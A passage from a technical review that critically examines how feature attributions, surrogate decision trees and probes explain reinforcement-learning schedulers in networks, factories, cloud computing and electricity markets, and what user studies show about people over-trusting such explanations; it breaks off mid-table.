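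Whoever controls the model or the reference data can also make attributions misleading. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) note this risk for explanations in general.

### Surrogate decision trees

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates a complex one. Unlike a set of attributions, a surrogate decision tree gives conditions and thresholds that someone can follow from the inputs to a decision.

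Li, Lan and Papka (2024), in *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling*, built an interpretable model of a cluster scheduler. The scheduler was a neural network that estimated the expected return from starting a job, based on the job's size, its estimated running time and how busy the cluster was. It considered the first 20 jobs in the queue and started the one with the highest estimate.

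A tree trained once on the network's past estimates imitated the network poorly. Small errors led the tree to start different jobs, which produced queues missing from its training data. The researchers therefore let the tree run the queue, added the network's estimates for the resulting states to the training data, and retrained the tree. They repeated this five times. They also limited training to states with more than three waiting jobs, where the choice of job matters most, and this made the tree up to 48 per cent smaller.

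The trees were tested on 2,500 jobs from each of two supercomputers, using records from 1998 to 2005. With 10 or 12 levels, the trees' average waits and slowdowns (time from submission to completion divided by running time) were within 3 per cent of the network's on one machine and 5 per cent on the other.

The trees also exposed a badly chosen reward. The researchers wanted to minimise the average slowdown, so they tried a reward that penalised each job for its slowdown so far. The resulting tree split mainly on waiting time and behaved much like first come, first served. When they instead penalised each job by one divided by its running time, the tree favoured short jobs, and average waits and slowdowns were up to 66 per cent lower. A global summary of attributions might also have shown that waiting time mattered, but the tree showed the rule the scheduler had learned.

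The tree and the network can have similar average performance and still make different decisions. If the tree swapped two jobs of the same size and length, the average wait would barely change, but one job's owner would receive an explanation for a decision the network never made. Li and colleagues compared average performance but not how often the two chose the same job. An operator who wants to use a tree to explain individual decisions should measure that agreement and discard the tree's explanation wherever the choices differ.

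The operator could also run the tree in place of the network, which would make the tree's rules the scheduler's actual rules. The tree took about 0.0003 seconds to select a job, compared with 0.02 seconds for the network. Its rules could still take some effort to follow, since a tree with 10 levels of conditions can have 1,024 different endings.

Fiandrino and colleagues instead studied how their mobile-network agent moved from one action to the next, using a graph in which each node is an action with a record of its observed effects. This method can describe patterns over time that a separate attribution for each decision would miss, such as allocation changes that reduced the amount of data sent.

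### Looking inside the model

Neither counterfactuals nor surrogate trees can distinguish the planner from the rule-based scheduler, because both methods work from the model's outputs. Reading the program would show which one it is. For a neural network, researchers have to study its activations, the numbers its internal units produce as it processes a case.

A probe is a small model trained to predict some quantity from a network's activations. An analyst looking for planning could record a scheduler's activations in thousands of queue states and train a probe to predict how long the second job would wait if the first one started. Success would show that the activations contain this information, but not that the scheduler uses it to plan. In the two-job example, the second job's wait equals the first job's running time, so the probe would also succeed on a network that had learned the simple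 rule.

The analyst can also alter the activations that carry the predicted wait and check whether the decision changes. This would not be enough in the two-job example, because the rule also depends on that number. A better test would use queues in which the simulated wait differs from every input, for example because several jobs share the machine.

Sparse autoencoders separate a model's activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that people can recognise what each one represents. An analyst can use them without first choosing a quantity to look for.

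*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that probes and sparse autoencoders can succeed on trained models but are not guaranteed to. Standard training optimises only for good predictions, so it does not create understandable internal variables that the predictions depend on. The paper is about language models, but a scheduler trained only to maximise its expected return has the same problem.

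## Judging published explanations of schedulers

Researchers have applied feature attribution to learned schedulers in communication networks, factories, cloud computing and electricity markets. They often judge the explanations by whether they make sense to an expert in the field. This is a weak test, because an expert can usually think of a reason for a feature to matter in either direction. A stricter test is possible using the scheduler's inputs, rewards and past decisions.

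### Network requests refused despite spare capacity

A network slice is a virtual network with its own share of a physical network's processors and bandwidth. In *Verifying Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Network Slice Admission Control*, Asdikian, Amro and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to admit or refuse requests for slices.

The simulated network had 15 nodes, each with 50 to 80 units of processor capacity. In every training episode, 50 requests arrived one after another. Each request needed three nodes, with 5 to 20 units of processor capacity on each node and 5 to 10 units of bandwidth on each link. An admitted slice kept its resources until the episode ended. At the midpoint of each range, the 50 requests needed about 1,875 units of processor capacity, but the network had only about 975, so the agent had to refuse many requests.

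An optimiser checked whether the network could have served each request, including those the agent refused. The agent admitted 42 per cent of the requests, all of which the network could serve. It refused 29 per cent that the network could not have served and 29 per cent that it could, so it turned away about four in ten of the requests that could have been served.

Asdikian and colleagues used SVERL, the conditional method described earlier, to explain why the agent refused feasible requests. Of the agent's 14 features, those with the largest mean absolute attributions described how well connected the nodes were, how many links the slices occupied, and how much bandwidth and processor capacity was in use or free. The request's demands ranked near the bottom. The researchers concluded that the agent was responding to the state of the network, especially congestion, and that each request's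 needs had little effect on its decisions.

#### Testing the ranking

Asdikian and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to disregard the requests' demands because the requests were similar. All the requests belonged to the same type of service and needed three nodes, but one could need four times as much processor capacity as another. Similarity therefore does not convincingly explain why the agent would disregard processor demand.

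The choice of cases could also hide the effect of a request's size. The explanations cover only refused requests that would have fitted in the remaining capacity, so they leave out any that were too large. Comparing the refused requests with admitted ones at the same level of congestion would be a better test of whether size mattered.

Six of the features measure congestion. Used and free capacity add up to a fixed total, for both processors and bandwidth, and the numbers of occupied nodes and links also rise as the network fills. SVERL shares credit among related features, so its attributions cannot show which of these six the agent relies on. Sharing also lowers the rank of each feature. If six features that always move together share an attribution of 0.6, each receives only 0.1. Credit sharing therefore does not undermine the finding that congestion outranks the request's demands, and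 the ranking may understate congestion's importance.

The two highest-ranked features, the average and standard deviation of the nodes' degrees (their numbers of links), are harder to interpret. Asdikian and colleagues take low values to mean that the physical network is poorly connected. But a feature that never changes has an attribution of zero, and these two never changed if every episode used the same 15-node network.

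The degree features could instead describe the links that still have spare bandwidth, or the shape of the request. Three nodes have an average degree of 4/3 in a line and 2 in a triangle. If the features describe the request, the two most important features contradict the main finding. The number of nodes also ranks above the request's processor demand, although it was fixed at 15 for the physical network and three for every request.

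The agent's decisions depend on its memory as well as the 14 features. Its neural network begins with a memory layer meant to help it distinguish a brief shortage from a lasting one, so two moments with identical features can lead to different decisions. The memory has no attribution of its own, and some of its influence may appear under features that reflect the past, such as the number of occupied links.

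It is also unclear which output the published chart explains. Its axis runs to 6, but an attribution for an action probability cannot exceed 1. The researchers extracted both action probabilities and predicted returns from the agent, and they converted the SVERL results into another format for plotting. If the chart shows predicted returns, it explains the agent's estimate of future reward, not why the agent refused a request.

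#### What the rewards add

The rewards suggest a reason for the refusals that the attributions leave out.

| Agent's decision | Request fits | Request does not fit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Admit | Revenue-to-cost ratio, from 0 to 1 | −0.4 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0.4 |

The agent earns 0.4 for correctly refusing a request, which is almost as much as it earns for admitting one with a ratio of 0.5. The following calculation is not in the paper, but it uses the paper's rewards. Let $p$ be the probability that a request fits and $r$ its revenue-to-cost ratio. Looking only at the immediate reward, admitting the request is better if

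$$pr-0.4(1-p)>0.4(1-p)$$

which simplifies to

$$p>\frac{0.8}{r+0.8}$$

With a ratio of 0.5, refusing gives a higher average reward unless the request has more than about a 62 per cent chance of fitting. At 60 per cent, for example, the average reward is 0.16 for refusing and 0.14 for admitting, so the agent would refuse a request that probably fits.

The agent's uncertainty is reasonable because its features give the total free capacity but not where that capacity is. Sixty free processor units could be spread over three nodes with 20 units each, which is enough for any request, or over 15 nodes with 4 units each, which is too little for even the smallest.

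If correct refusals earned nothing, the break-even probability would fall from 62 to 44 per cent. Congestion could be the feature with the largest attribution under either set of rewards, since a full network makes any request less likely to fit. An operator who saw only the attributions would not know that the reward for correct refusals had made the agent more cautious.

This calculation covers a single step, whereas the agent also takes later rewards into account. Admitting a slice uses capacity that a more profitable request might need, but a full network lets the agent earn 0.4 for every later refusal. *Towards Transparent 6G AI-RAN*, a survey of explainable network slicing by Guo, Zhong and colleagues, warns that attributions for current features can mislead when an action's value comes from lower future congestion.

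Retraining the agent with the optimiser's answer, "fits" or "does not fit", as an extra feature could help show why it refuses feasible requests. If the refusals stopped, the likely cause would be uncertainty about whether the current request fits. If they continued, the agent would probably be saving capacity for later requests.

Asdikian and colleagues conclude that their explanations can help operators check and refine a policy before using it. They do not report a refined policy or any test of the explanations' stability or faithfulness.

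### Choosing the next product in a factory

Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI*, studied an agent developed for a large German manufacturer of household appliances. One station makes eight types of semi-finished product, which go into a store with limited space until one of four final-assembly stations needs them. The agent chooses which type to make in the next lot of 50. The researchers explained 103 of its decisions, using synthetic data designed to resemble real production.

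The agent took 33 features as input. For each product type, the features were the demand over the next 24 hours, the demand for the rest of the planning period, how long the stock would last, and whether the station had just made that type. The remaining feature was how full the store was.

The rewards penalised the agent for shortages and for the work of switching between products. Fischer and colleagues measured the risk of a shortage by dividing a product's demand over the next 24 hours by the time its stock would last. They called this ratio "criticality". From the two parts of the reward, they wrote two hypotheses before computing the attributions:

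- Shortage: high demand and low stock make the agent more likely to choose a product.
- Set-up effort: the agent tends to continue with the product it has just made.

Writing hypotheses in advance makes it harder to invent a reason for whatever the attributions show. Basing the hypotheses on the rewards also connects the attributions to the agent's objective, which the admission study did not do.

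However, the researchers had already examined the same 103 decisions when they wrote the hypotheses, so they knew which products the agent had made, in what order, and how much stock each had. Some of the agreement they found may therefore reflect patterns they had already seen. For example, they accepted an attribution that favoured making product 1 after product 5 because the station had made it only after product 5.

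#### Deep SHAP against Input x Gradient

Fischer and colleagues compared Deep SHAP with a simpler method called Input x Gradient, which multiplies a feature's value by the slope of the output with respect to that feature:

$$R_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The two methods agreed only on the products with the clearest patterns. The agent never chose products 2, 3, 4 or 6 in these data.

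| Product | Deep SHAP | Input x Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supports both hypotheses | Supports both hypotheses |
| 5 | Supports both hypotheses | Supports both hypotheses |
| 7 | Partly supports both hypotheses | Weakly supports shortage, does not support set-up effort |
| 8 | Supports shortage, and mostly one side of set-up effort | Weakly supports shortage, does not support set-up effort |

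The methods may differ on set-up effort because of their formulas. The agent made only 13 lots of product 8, so the feature "product 8 was made last" was 0 for most decisions. Input x Gradient assigns an attribution of 0 to any feature whose value is 0. If the attribution were 0.4 in 13 decisions and 0 in the other 90, the average would be only 0.05, even if the feature mattered whenever it applied.

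Deep SHAP compares each case with a reference, so a feature with value 0 can receive an attribution if the reference contains 1s for that feature. Its support for set-up effort came mainly from cases with a 0, where the station had not just made product 8 and the agent was less likely to choose that product. The disagreement therefore may not reveal anything about the agent.

The researchers also tested a second week, in which the agent made only products 4 and 5. Deep SHAP again matched the hypotheses. Input x Gradient gave contradictory results for some features, although it supported the hypothesis about set-up effort for product 4. Testing a week with a different mix of products is a strength of this study, since few of the others check their explanations under new conditions.

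Fischer and colleagues preferred Deep SHAP partly because its attributions matched their hypotheses more often. Agreement with expectations does not make an attribution method more accurate. If the agent had learned a bad rule, a faithful explanation would contradict the experts' expectations, and a method whose results always matched those expectations would hide the bad rule.

One result also contradicts the researchers' interpretation. In their table for Input x Gradient, the stock of product 6 has an attribution of −0.06, so a high stock of product 6 counted against making product 5. They report that high stocks of products 1, 6 and 8 favoured making product 5, as the shortage hypothesis predicts. The effect is small, but larger in magnitude than some they cite as support.

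#### Hypotheses that predict opposite signs

If the agent is avoiding set-up effort, having just made a product should raise the probability of making it again. If the agent is responding to shortages, having just made a product may lower that probability when another product has become more urgent. Similarly, a high stock of a product should count against making more of it, but the agent may continue with it to avoid a switch. Whether the attribution is positive or negative, one of these hypotheses can explain it.

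Agreement with a hypothesis is much less informative when either sign counts as support. Suppose a hypothesis predicts one sign for each of the four products the agent made. Random signs would match all four predictions only 1 time in 16 on average, but they would always match if either sign counted.

Fischer and colleagues state a condition that could make the test valid. If having just made a product lowers the probability of making it again, another product should have high criticality, and the agent should choose that product next. One of their examples fits this condition: the agent switched from product 5, whose criticality was 0, to product 8, whose criticality was 1.098.

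Criticality can be calculated for every decision, so the condition is refutable. But the researchers relied mainly on overall patterns in their plots and explained exceptions afterwards. For instance, high demand for product 1 over the rest of the planning period favoured making product 8. They suggested that product 8 might have been more urgent over the next 24 hours, which could have been checked in the records.

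A stricter test would fix the predictions for each situation in advance:

1. Calculate the criticality of every product at each decision.
2. If no other product is more critical than the one just made, predict a positive attribution for having just made it.
3. If another product is more critical by a chosen margin, predict that its demand and stock have positive attributions for switching to it.
4. Choose a pass mark, such as 90 per cent of decisions, and test the predictions on a week that nobody has examined.
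5. Train a second agent with no penalty for set-up effort, and check whether the attribution for the last product moves towards zero.

The last step matters most because it checks whether the explanation changes when the agent's objective changes. If both agents pass the set-up test equally well, the test is probably detecting something else, such as long runs of demand for one product.

The study has another weakness. The researchers could not use the agent's original neural network with the explanation software, so they rebuilt it and copied the weights. The rebuilt network disagreed with the original in only five cases, but an explanation for any of those would describe a choice the original agent did not make. The researchers also did not measure how closely the outputs matched in the remaining cases, and a small difference in an output can change its attributions without changing the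 choice.

### Explaining an imitation of an optical-network agent

In *Towards Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Optical Networks* (Ayoub, Natalino and Monti, 2024), three of the researchers on the admission study had earlier explained an agent for optical networks, which carry data as light. The agent either chose one of five routes for each new connection or refused it. A connection needs a block of free spectrum slots along its route.

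The researchers recorded the agent's 28 features and its choices, trained a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) to predict those choices, and applied SHAP to the forest rather than to the agent. The forest's accuracy ranged from 77 to 94 per cent across three versions of the agent and several splits of the data.

These figures are less reassuring for refusals, the decisions the researchers wanted to explain. In the worst split, the agent refused in only 67 per cent of the cases where the forest predicted a refusal. As with any surrogate, the explanation is useful only where the forest and the agent made the same choice, and even then they could have reached it in different ways.

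Ayoub and colleagues varied the rewards, so their study usefully complements the admission case. Two agents earned 1 for a successful connection, but the first earned 0 otherwise and the second earned −1. A third had the same rewards as the second, but the software prevented it from choosing routes that lacked capacity.

The attributions differed considerably between the three agents. The number of free slots on the shortest route was the most important feature for the first agent but relatively unimportant for the third. The researchers concluded that changing the environment changed what the agent relied on. This is plausible, but they trained only one agent of each kind, so some of the difference could be variation between training runs.

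The rewards also help interpret a puzzling result for the first agent, in which many free slots on the third or fourth shortest route sometimes favoured refusal. Refusing and trying a route without enough capacity both earned this agent 0, so refusing could never bring a higher immediate reward than an attempt. If the agent did refuse feasible connections, it either was saving capacity or had not learned the best policy. The attribution could also arise because the forest imitated the agent incorrectly. Running the agent itself on altered cases would help distinguish these explanations.

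### A wrong decision in cloud computing

*Towards understanding of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents used in Cloud Resource Management* (Małota, Koperek and Funika, 2023) studied agents that add or remove virtual machines as demand changes. It used Integrated Gradients instead of SHAP. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from a reference case to the explained case, averages the slope of the output with respect to each feature along that line, and multiplies each average by the change in that feature.

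In one decision, an agent removed a large machine even though processors were busy, jobs had been waiting a long time and few machines were running. The attributions showed that high processor use had favoured the removal. The researchers judged the decision wrong because a human operator would have added machines or done nothing.

The attribution gave the researchers something to investigate, since high processor use should not normally be a reason to remove a machine. But the inputs and the action alone showed that the decision was odd, and the researchers do not report finding the cause or correcting it.

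The reward could be part of the cause. A machine cost $0.20 an hour and each second of delay to a task cost $0.00001, so running one machine for an hour cost as much as 20,000 seconds of delay, or about five and a half hours. An agent could earn more by removing a machine and letting some jobs wait. Whether this removal earned more depends on how many jobs it delayed. Małota and colleagues compared the decision with what an operator would do, but not with the choice that would have earned the most reward.

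The study did test one conclusion drawn from its attributions. The proportion of recently submitted jobs that were waiting had very little influence on one agent, so the researchers retrained the agent without this feature. The new agent performed about as well and had nearly the same attributions for the remaining features. This suggests that the agent did not need the feature, although it still had related information about all waiting jobs.

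Their study also shows a better way to explain how an agent uses the past. Some of their models took the last 15 time steps as separate inputs, so each earlier reading received its own attribution. In one agent, almost all the influence came from the three most recent steps. The researchers suggested using a shorter history to speed up training, but did not report trying it. The admission agent's memory layer hides how much earlier requests affected its refusals, and a similar design would show this.

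### Electricity bids after 15 training episodes

An electricity market allocates production among power plants according to the prices they bid. ASSUME's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Tutorial*, part of the documentation for an open-source market simulator, explains an agent that sets two bid prices for a large nuclear plant, one for its minimum output and one for its additional, flexible output. The agent receives 38 features, including forecasts of demand and prices over the next 12 hours.

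The tutorial trains the agent for only 15 episodes and then applies Kernel SHAP. It states that the agent has not learned much and that all the attributions are very small. The price forecast for seven hours ahead ranks first for both bids. The tutorial gives an economic interpretation of the results but calls it speculation. It also warns that its description matches the plots only if the user keeps the same random seed.

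That warning is good practice, but it means the attributions are not yet evidence of a bidding strategy. A researcher would first need to train the agent until its performance settled, then repeat the training with other random seeds.

The plant's most important behaviour, raising the market price, is visible without attributions. During the first nine hours of the simulated day, it pushed the price to almost 100 euros per megawatt-hour, the highest bid its settings allowed. Before the learning agent controlled the plant, the price in those hours had stayed below 50 euros. The tutorial deliberately made the plant five times as large as a typical one and removed competing plants. The attributions divide each bid among the forecasts and other inputs, but they do not show that the plant could raise the market price.

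### Training an agent on its own explanations

In the studies so far, researchers explained an agent after training it. *Explanation-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy 6G RAN Slicing* (Rezazadeh, Chergui and Mangues-Bafalluy, 2023) made the explanation part of the training. Its agents divided a base station's radio capacity among three network slices. Each agent had three features: signal quality, traffic and the capacity left by the other agents.

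Besides the usual reward for meeting the slices' needs, an agent received a bonus when its SHAP attributions were concentrated on few features. The calculation first turns the absolute attributions into shares that add up to 1, and then computes their entropy, which is low when one share dominates:

$$q_i=\frac{e^{|\phi_i|}}{\sum_j e^{|\phi_j|}},\qquad H=-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i$$

The bonus is 1 divided by the highest entropy in a batch of recorded decisions. The researchers regard a decision as more certain when its attributions are more concentrated.

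The agents trained with the bonus performed better. For the slice that needed fast responses, median latency was 1.9 milliseconds, compared with 3.5 for an agent trained without the bonus. For a slice serving many small devices, the highest share of dropped traffic, excluding outliers, was 5.2 per cent, compared with 7.9 without the bonus.

Better explanations may not have caused this improvement. The paper does not report repeated training runs, so chance could account for some of it. The bonus also changed the size of the rewards, which can affect learning on its own. An agent with a random bonus of similar size would have been a useful comparison. The learning curves are not comparable, because only the new method's curve includes the bonus.

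The formula also measures something other than concentration. The table applies it to single decisions. The first two rows use made-up attributions in the same proportions, and the last two use decisions that Rezazadeh and colleagues published.

| Decision | Absolute attributions | Entropy | Bonus |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Small attributions | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Ten times larger | 10, 5, 2.5 | 0.045 | 22 |
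| Published, early in training | 4.32, 1.84, 0.87 | 0.39 | 2.5 |
| Published, after 500 episodes | 3.5, 1.69, 0.9 | 0.61 | 1.6 |

Making every attribution ten times larger multiplies the bonus by more than 20, even though it doesn't change the features' relative importance. An agent could therefore get a larger bonus by making more extreme allocations. Dividing each attribution by the total before computing the entropy would avoid this.

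The two published decisions also do not illustrate the intended effect. Under the researchers' formula, the early decision would earn a larger bonus than the later one, which they present as an example of what the agent had learned. Two decisions are not enough to establish a trend, but a plot of the entropy over all of training would have shown whether the explanations became more concentrated.

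Even a correct measure of concentration would not measure how well an agent allocates resources. An agent that based every allocation on signal quality and ignored traffic would have very concentrated attributions but might serve the slices badly. Concentration also does not measure how certain an agent is about its action, since an agent can rely on one feature and still rate two actions almost equally.

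Using attributions as a reward when training a scheduler makes them less useful for auditing it. If training favours simple-looking explanations, an auditor who later finds a simple explanation learns little about whether the scheduler is sound. The auditor would need a test that was not used in training, such as changing the inputs and observing the allocations.

### Which checks the studies made

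Guo and colleagues recommend measuring whether an explanation agrees with the policy and stays stable under small changes, and whether the changes it suggests alter the decision. They also recommend controlled studies with operators. The six cases included few of these checks.

| Case | What the researchers explained | Checks on the explanation | Changes tested afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network admission | Feasible requests the agent refused | None reported | None |
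| Appliance factory | A rebuilt copy of the agent | Hypotheses, a second method and a second week | None |
| Optical network | A random forest imitating the agent | Accuracy of the imitation | None |
| Cloud computing | The agents themselves | Retraining without a low-ranked feature | Removal of that feature |
| Electricity bidding | An agent after brief training | None reported | None |
| Radio capacity | Agents during and after training | None reported | A bonus based on SHAP |

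None of the studies retrained the same agent with several random seeds to see whether the reasons for a decision stayed the same, and none reported changing the features of a disputed decision to see whether the explanation had identified what would reverse it. Both checks are practical here because the researchers had simulators and could run their agents as often as they liked.

The candidates in these schedulers are network requests, products, machines and bids, not people competing for something like a hospital bed, an organ or a home. The studies therefore include no affected person who could dispute a reason or supply information the scheduler lacked. Fischer and colleagues wrote their hypotheses for production planners and left studies with users to future work.

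No study used an attribution to find a fault, corrected it and then showed that the scheduler improved. The cloud study came closest, but it removed an unnecessary feature and left the wrong decision unexplained. The radio study improved performance without first using an explanation to diagnose a problem. The clearest diagnosis came from a different method, a surrogate decision tree, which revealed a badly chosen reward in Li and colleagues' cluster scheduler.

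Researchers could also test whether the admission agent's reward leads it to refuse feasible requests. They could remove the reward for correct refusals, retrain the agent with several seeds, and count the feasible requests it still refused and the infeasible ones it admitted. If it refused fewer feasible requests and still admitted almost no infeasible ones, they would have found a cause of the unnecessary refusals and a way to correct it.

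## Presenting attributions to operators and affected people

A correct attribution can still mislead the person reading it. It may also increase their trust in a scheduler without helping them judge its decisions. Researchers have looked for both effects by showing SHAP explanations to data scientists, fraud analysts and members of the public.

### Data scientists who trusted the plots

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested whether data scientists could use explanations to find faults in a model. The researchers gave 11 people at a large technology company a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, and they planted faults in its data. For example, they changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the predictions jumped at that age. Five participants used SHAP, and the other six used a tool for generalised additive models,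 which add up a separate curve for each feature.

On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, but they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One user of the other tool saw the jump at age 38, could not explain it, and decided it made sense because the plot showed it clearly.

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. Some saw genuine plots, while others saw plots with the feature names rearranged to make the least important features appear most important. The rearranged plots lowered people's confidence in the model but not their willingness to deploy it. Only 18 per cent of all participants rated the model's readiness as low. SHAP users also read their plots less accurately than users of the other tool and reported more mental effort.

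Every participant saw plots, so the survey cannot show whether data scientists would have judged the model better without plots. The two tools also explained different models, which may account for part of the difference between the tools.

### Whether people decide better or only feel surer

Measuring only accuracy can miss a change in how people use a model. Suppose an operator reviews 100 scheduling decisions, of which 80 are right, and every rejection turns a wrong decision into a right one or a right decision into a wrong one.

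| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right decisions accepted | 72 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Wrong decisions accepted | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Right outcomes in total | 82 | 82 |

The operator is no more accurate with the explanation than without it, but now accepts most of the scheduler's mistakes. This is over-reliance, which a study can detect only if some of the scheduler's recommendations are wrong.

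*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* measured accuracy and confidence separately. Its 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 judgements about whether a case was a risk, using data on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. They saw the model's score either alone or with a bar chart of the four largest Shapley attributions and short written reasons. The study compared eight ways of filling in unknown features. The table gives odds ratios for six of them. For accuracy and confidence, an odds ratio above 1 means higher odds than with no explanation. The odds ratios for clarity are relative to the average explanation.

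| How the method fills in unknown features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| From reference cases (interventional) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| From reference cases, each feature separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| With values likely given the known ones (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| With the average value | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| With zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| From cases with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

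None of the eight methods changed accuracy significantly, but several raised confidence. An odds ratio of 1.58 would raise the share of decisions someone felt strongly confident about from 50 to 61 per cent.

The study found no evidence that explanations improved decisions, but its accuracy results are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. For conditional attribution, the standard error gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.68 to 1.44 for the odds ratio. If people were right 70 per cent of the time without an explanation, they could be right anywhere from 61 to 77 per cent of the time with one.

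The paper warns of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when it is wrong. Greater confidence makes this bias more likely but does not show that it occurred. Participants were much less accurate when the model's score was far off, which could mean that they followed the score or that those cases were hard for everyone.

The last row of the table matters for schedulers because it resembles comparing a refused job only with jobs that started. People found such explanations confusing, but every method used the same screen layout, so the result does not show how people would respond to a comparison explained in words.

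Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, also tested understanding. They randomly assigned 236 people recruited online to receive no explanation, SHAP scores, a point counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. The point counterfactual described a single altered house that the model would have valued at 50,000 less. The interval counterfactual gave a range of values for each feature.

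Participants first estimated the prices of 20 houses while seeing the model's prediction and any explanation their group received. On the researchers' transformed scale, the SHAP group's errors were about 0.1 standard deviations smaller than those of the group without explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). Participants then tried to predict the model's output for 20 new houses, and no kind of explanation helped significantly. Finally, they chose for each of 30 houses whether to use the model's estimate or their own. The SHAP group chose the model about as often as the group without explanations.

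Interval counterfactuals improved price estimates by about 0.16 standard deviations and made people choose the model more often when they had all the information about a house. The paper found no significant differences between the types of explanation, so it does not establish that interval counterfactuals work better than SHAP, although it calls them superior to the other explanations. Relying more on the model was reasonable in this task, because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves.

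Studies that measure only trust can give much more favourable results. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports combining SHAP with text from a language model increased their trust in a heartbeat classifier. The survey did not measure whether the reports helped them catch the classifier's errors. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a position paper, cites an experiment in which, when the model was wrong, people did best with the forms of help they liked and trusted least.

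*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies that found inconsistent effects of explanations on trust, understanding and performance. An operator therefore cannot assume that a SHAP plot will help its staff, even if one helped people elsewhere.

### The missing studies of schedulers

No controlled experiment appears to have tested Shapley attributions with dispatchers, production planners, network operators or workers assigned to shifts. The closest studies concern other kinds of explanation.

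*Explaining Preference-driven Schedules* (2022) interviewed ten team managers and assistants at J.P. Morgan who had used a tool to make staff schedules. Their justifications for the same scenarios differed greatly, and some were detailed while others were general. Because they made the schedules, their answers may not reflect what staff who work the shifts want to know.

In *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (2024), survey participants chose questions to ask about a plan for assigning vehicles to passengers. The options included whether a passenger would arrive too late and why the passenger was not assigned to a particular vehicle. Attributing the chosen vehicle's score to its features would not answer either question.

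Results on fraud and house prices transfer only partly to scheduling and resource allocation. Whether a job should start depends on the rest of the queue and the free capacity, which a bar chart of one job's features leaves out, whereas a house's features are the same whatever else is for sale. The right decision may also be unknown, so researchers would have to simulate what would have happened under other schedules.

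Experience could matter too, because operators see the same scheduler every day and may learn when it goes wrong, whereas the house-price participants spent at most half an hour with the model. People whose jobs are waiting usually need to know whether to wait, resubmit or report a mistake, rather than whether to accept a recommendation. Neither the fraud study nor the house-price study tested decisions like these.

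### Causes, advice and fairness

Misreadings of attribution plots are more likely to carry over to scheduling because they depend on what a plot leaves out, which is the same for a given kind of plot in any field.

People often mistake an attribution for a real-world cause. In the operating-theatre example, the surgeon added 25 minutes to the forecast. A manager might conclude that the surgeon is slow, but the surgeon may simply take the hardest cases. Moving the patient to another surgeon would then shorten the forecast without shortening the operation. Sarpong and Commey call this confusion a major source of misinterpretation where the stakes are high.

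People also invent causes to explain what a plot shows. One SHAP user in Kaur and colleagues' survey accepted that widowed people were likely to earn more because they were more likely to inherit, although the plot contained no information about inheritance.

Readers may also treat an attribution as advice. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) gives the example of someone who correctly sees which features mattered most, but wrongly infers from a negative attribution that increasing the feature would improve the outcome. Job A's owner could take the −4 for GPUs as advice to ask for fewer, although in the earlier counterfactuals no smaller request would have started the job.

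The SHAP user who explained the incomes of widowed people also thought that the model did "not seem to be very much impacted by ethnicity or gender bias", because its top features looked reasonable. A low rank for a sensitive feature does not prove that the model is fair, because proxies such as project codes can stand in for that feature and averages hide rare effects. A chart of the top four features also omits every feature ranked lower. To check for unfair treatment, an auditor could compare how long similar jobs from different departments wait.

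### Putting the limits beside the numbers

Xuan and colleagues studied how to correct such misreadings. They interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. The explanations were SHAP attributions, counterfactuals and curves showing how the score changed as one feature varied. Participants usually read the contents of an explanation correctly, but when they wanted information it lacked, they often assumed something about how it worked and reached an answer anyway.

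Giving people more explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct these answers. The researchers therefore built a chatbot that tells people what the current explanation covers and why their conclusion does not follow from it, then offers an explanation that answers their question. In an online study with 316 participants, this chatbot significantly improved people's ability to recognise unsupported conclusions, for both SHAP attributions and the curves. The study measured how well people understood the explanations, so it does not show that they would make better decisions.

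Kaur and colleagues gave their participants tutorials, but few could accurately describe what the plots showed. For a scheduler, this suggests stating the limits of the attributions next to them instead of in a manual.

The format also affects how people respond. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared how members of the public and medical students responded to SHAP and to Occlusion-1, which hides one feature at a time. Participants trusted Occlusion-1 more and felt they understood it better. Once the researchers took format into account, Occlusion-1 kept its advantage only when it was shown as text and SHAP as a chart, which suggests that people mainly preferred text.

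Specialists may want something different. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals preferred SHAP bar charts for a quick overview and thought counterfactuals were better kept for doubtful or high-stakes cases. Both studies measured what people liked or felt they understood, so they are more useful for choosing a layout than for judging how explanations affect the quality of decisions.

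Small details of a chart can also cause errors. One participant in Kaur and colleagues' study asked whether they needed calipers to judge the sizes in a force plot, and many participants did not notice that different plots had different scales. Printing the number beside each bar and using the same scale for every job would avoid both problems.

### Two versions of the two-job explanation

The operator of the cluster needs enough detail to check the decision and repeat the calculation. This version fits on one screen.

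| Item | Text for the operator |
|---|---|
| Decision | Job B started. Job A is waiting. Only one of them could start. |
| Target | Job A's score, which is −3 |
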